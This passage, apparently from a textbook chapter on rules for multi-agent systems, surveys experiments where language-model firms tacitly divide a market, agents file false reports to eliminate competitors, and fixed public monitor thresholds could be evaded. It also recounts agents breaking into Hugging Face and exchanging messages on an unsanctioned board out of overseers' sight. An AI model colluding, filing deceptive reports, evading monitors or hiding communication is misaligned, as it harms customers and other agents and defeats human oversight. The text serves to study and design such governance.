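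Some encounters have no stable law. Suppose one robot wants to share an aisle with another, which wants to be alone. Whichever aisle the law assigns to each robot, one of them would rather switch. Allowing both aisles doesn't help in Tennenholtz's example, because all the payoffs are different, so one allowed action is always better than the other. The designer has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine, or make the switch impossible.

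Finding a stable law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete. The problem becomes manageable if one agent has far fewer actions than the other. If the first has 10 actions and the second has 1,024, the designer can go through the 1,023 non-empty sets of actions that the law might allow the first agent, and work out for each set what the law would have to allow the second.

The tunnel does have a stable law. Suppose going first is worth 2 to a train, going second 1, waiting while the other also waits 0, and a crash −100. If the law sends train 1 first, train 2 would get −100 instead of 1 by entering too, and train 1 would get 0 instead of 2 by waiting. An operator that understands this has no reason to break the law, even if nobody can punish it. The same holds for the report rule once the trains have exchanged their urgencies, because the train that has to wait would only cause a crash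 by going. However, the operators can still exaggerate their urgency beforehand.

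## Language-model agents: rules in the prompt and rules on observed conduct

A stable law works at the tunnel because the designer can calculate what an operator will do from how much it values going first, waiting and crashing. This is much harder for an agent that runs on a large language model. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that result from training, and even the company that trained the model can't tell from them how the agent will act on a given rule. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls an agent probabilistic if nobody can predict the outcome of its actions in advance, for reasons that include its huge number of internal parameters and its unknown current state.

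Rules for such agents are easy to state, however. A designer can write "do not make deceptive claims" in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it acts. The auction's governors couldn't apply that rule, whereas a language model can recognise many deceptive claims. But a rule in the prompt doesn't block violations or attach consequences to them, so the designer has to watch the agents to find out whether they obey. Alternatively, the designer can attach consequences to the agents' observable conduct, whatever happens inside the model.

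### A market with two firms

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Language models make the decisions for two firms, which both sell products A and B. If the firms together produce *Q* units of a product, its price is 100 − *Q*/2. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2's costs are reversed. Neither firm can make more than 100 units per round.

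If the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂ units of product A, firm 1's profit from it is

(100 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2 − 40) × *q*₁.

This is highest when *q*₁ = 60 − *q*₂/2. The same calculation with a cost of 50 gives *q*₂ = 50 − *q*₁/2 for firm 2. Both conditions hold when firm 1 makes about 46.7 units and firm 2 about 26.7. For product B, the two firms' quantities are swapped. These quantities are the market's Nash equilibrium.

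The firms can earn more if each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other product to its competitor:

| | Equilibrium | Divided market | Firm 1 also sells B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output of A and B | 46.7 and 26.7 | 60 and 0 | 60 and 20 |
| Firm 2's output of A and B | 26.7 and 46.7 | 0 and 60 | 0 and 60 |
| Price of A | 63.3 | 70 | 70 |
| Price of B | 63.3 | 70 | 60 |
| Firm 1's profit | 1,444 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
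| Firm 2's profit | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Dividing the market gives each firm an extra 356 per round at the customers' expense. Firm 1 could gain another 200 by also selling some B, but firm 2 would see this in the figures and could retaliate in the next round. The firms can therefore keep the market divided without exchanging messages.

### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market under three conditions. In the first, the prompt told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and contained no rule against collusion. In the second, the prompt also contained a fixed "constitution" that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. It included a warning that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, but there was no penalty for breaking the rules.

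The third condition used a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them:

| State | Effect on the firm | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Warning |
| Warning | Public notice without a financial penalty | Active when the warning expires, or Fined if the signs of collusion persist |
| Fined | Loss of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200 | Active or Credited after recovery, or Suspended if coordination persists |
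| Credited | Short period of rehabilitation | Active |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Active when the suspension expires |

A program called the Oracle checks public market data for signs of collusion. It flags firms that change their output in the same direction at the same time, and firms whose outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds. It also measures how concentrated each market is and how far each firm specialises in one product. The Oracle uses only fixed thresholds, with no language model. A second program, the Controller, applies the penalties. It can make only the moves listed in the graph, and it logs each one.

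Every round, each firm's prompt includes a notice giving the firm's status and fines, the other firm's status, and advice on how to recover. A firm that recovers for two rounds can earn a credit, which lowers its fine rate. Apart from suspension, a form of regimentation, the system leaves the firms free to choose their quantities.

These fines, like the fine for false urgency reports at the tunnel, deter a purely profit-seeking firm only if the expected penalty at least matches the gain from collusion. In the example, the gain is 356 per round and the fine at the lowest rate is 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630, so the probability of a fine has to be at least 56 per cent. At the highest rate, a probability of 20 per cent is enough.

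### What the firms did

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each condition, which makes 90 runs per condition.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rate each run on a scale from 0 to 4 by comparing it with the equilibrium. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms share a market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. They measure specialisation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their mean. A run is rated tier 4, severe collusion, if, for example, concentration is more than 80 per cent above its equilibrium value or specialisation is more than 150 per cent above. The divided market in the example exceeds both limits.

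| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Tier 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Tier 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Tier 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average excess specialisation, more specialised firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |

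The rule in the prompt made little difference on average, but its effect depended on the model. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms. A designer who tested the wording only on Grok-4 Fast would have expected it to help.

The mean tier was lower with the governance graph for all six pairs of models. The *p*-values calculated from individual runs are tiny, but runs by the same pair are not fully independent. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat each pair as one observation, *p* is about 0.03, the lowest value their two-sided test can give with six pairs.

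The threat of penalties alone was not enough. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and only nine of the 90 runs had no enforcement action. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices contained repeated instructions to diversify across products, which were more specific than the constitution, and no condition used the notices without fines.

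The Oracle monitors concentration and specialisation, which also determine the tier, so an agent that learned to avoid penalties would improve its rating even if customers gained nothing. Firms' profits also fell under the governance graph, but the fines may partly explain this.

The tier can also be misleading about prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with their cheaper product, each product sells for 57.5, less than the equilibrium price of 63.3, and each firm earns slightly less than in equilibrium. The run would still count as severe collusion because specialisation is more than three times its equilibrium value. The scale measures how far the firms have divided the market, which may or may not raise prices.

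### Agents that report each other

A program can calculate market shares, but no simple formula detects a deceptive advertisement. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let the agents themselves report violations. They use three competitive tasks, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- *Marketing.* Between 16 and 64 agents advertise products on a social platform, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, prohibit deceptive claims, among other things.
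- *Chatbots.* Pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- *Fishing.* Between 4 and 20 agents catch fish in a shared lake. The stock regenerates unless they take too much, and the norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

All agents receive the norms in their prompts and can report others for breaking them. An agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the run.

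Half the agents in each run are "bad". In some runs, these are models that Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three tasks. Their "good" counterparts had the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the bad agents are prompted to win at all costs. One stronger version of the prompt hints at using reports against competitors, and another directly instructs the agents to do so.

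Stating the norms did not prevent violations. A stronger language model reviewed samples of 480 to 896 agents per task and found at least one violation by 38 per cent of the marketing agents, 62 per cent of the chatbots and 70 per cent of the fishing agents. The samples included both good and bad agents. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms substantially more often than the good ones in all three tasks, although neither group had been trained on anything similar.

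Ye and Steinhardt measure which agents a mechanism removes, but they don't compare these rates with runs without enforcement. Their results therefore show how accurately a mechanism selects violators, but don't show whether the threat of removal makes agents behave better.

### False reports

Under the simplest mechanism, the platform removes every agent that anybody reports. The fine-tuned bad agents reported competitors to get them removed, so the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot tasks. In the marketing task, one bad agent reasoned that it should report another agent because their products competed.

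The same models filed mostly accurate reports in the fishing task. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. In the marketing task, an agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. In the fishing task, it gains most from the removal of agents that take too many fish, which are also the ones breaking the norms. A designer might therefore get honest reports from selfish agents if violations harm the reporter directly.

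But this didn't work for the agents told to win at all costs. In the fishing task, they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt test four improvements:

- *Checked.* A small language model, the verifier, examines every report, and the platform removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
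- *Backfire.* The platform also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- *RepVote.* Each agent has a reputation, which determines how much its reports count. The verifier examines an agent once the reputations of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3.
- *EscRepVote.* This works like RepVote, but each false report costs more reputation than the last.

Under RepVote, an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reputation of

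(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A newcomer's reputation is 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces *f* in the formula with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*). The table gives the reputation of an agent that has filed only false reports, and the number of valid reports it would then need to get back to 2/3:

| False reports | RepVote: reputation | RepVote: valid reports needed | EscRepVote: reputation | EscRepVote: valid reports needed |
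|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

An agent could try to hide false reports among valid ones. If it files 300 reports and keeps its reputation at 2/3 or above, 100 of them can be false under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote.

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed as a run proceeds. They divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. The first three columns of scores are for fine-tuned bad agents. The last is the lowest score across all 12 combinations of task and type of bad agent:

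| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire did best when the prompts directly told bad agents to abuse reports, because those agents soon got themselves removed. It did worse than chance with the fine-tuned chatbots. Good agents sometimes file mistaken reports, and the verifier sometimes rejects correct ones, so Backfire also removes agents that were trying to help. EscRepVote, which only reduces a reporter's influence, came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

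### What each design has to detect

The governance graph and the reporting system both treat the language model as a black box, but they need different evidence:

| | Governance graph | Peer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Pattern in quantities and market shares | Breach of a norm in plain language |
| Who notices it | A program that sees all market data | Another agent, if it sees the violation and reports it |
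| Who confirms it | The same program, using fixed thresholds | A small language model that reads the target's last three rounds of actions |
| Main gap | Harm that doesn't affect the measured figures | Violations that nobody reports or the verifier misjudges |

Peer reporting can cover far more kinds of misconduct, but only when other agents see it. In the marketing task, agents see only the most popular posts from the previous round. With 64 agents and four posts on display, competitors don't see the other 60. A deceptive post that attracts few votes is therefore likely to go unreported, although it also does less harm.

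Neither design accounts for why an agent broke a rule. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose an architecture that monitors observable behaviour and then assesses the type of any disobedience. The system sanctions trolls and disregards their behaviour when revising the rules, but it can treat other disobedience as a sign that a rule needs reform. This assessment would be difficult with language models, because an agent's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its action.

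Rules on communication also require the designer to know the channels. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. A controller beside each agent can check every message on the approved channels and still miss such an exchange, just as the auction's rules miss the buyers' telephone call.

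### From simulations to deployed agents

The failures in these experiments are better evidence about real systems than the successes. A single population of agents that abuses reports is enough to show that a platform shouldn't remove accounts because of unchecked complaints. EscRepVote scored well against four types of bad agent, but that is much weaker evidence that it would withstand people who study the mechanism and design agents to defeat it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that an attacker could target the verifier, which has to read text that the attacker's agent wrote.

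The governance graph has a similar weakness, because its thresholds are fixed and public. More capable models than those in the experiment might collude just below them. The experiment also used a simple case, with two firms that couldn't talk to each other, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call for tests with more firms and explicit communication.

Setting the thresholds is harder outside a simulation too. To get relief from a fine, firms must bring the HHI down to 0.65 or less. That threshold is reasonable in the example, where the equilibrium value is about 0.54. But if each firm's more expensive product cost 60 a unit instead of 50, the cheaper producer in each market would have an 80 per cent share under ordinary competition, and the HHI would be 0.68. A fined firm could then compete as it would in equilibrium and never qualify for relief. A regulator that doesn't know the firms'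 costs can't easily tell which case it is dealing with.

EscRepVote could also become too harsh in a system that runs for longer than 15 rounds, because its penalties grow with the number of false reports, however many valid ones the agent has filed. If an honest agent is wrong once in every 20 reports, its reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports but 0.54 after 200, when its reports no longer trigger a check on their own. Over time, the most active honest reporters would lose their influence. Letting old mistakes expire would prevent this, but would also help an attacker who is willing to wait for its false reports to expire.

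Finally, the simulated agents can't open new accounts the way the banned seller did. On an open platform, each new account would start with a reputation of 2/3, and one owner could run a hundred of them at once. The platform could give newcomers a lower reputation, but then a single honest newcomer's report of a serious violation would not trigger a check.
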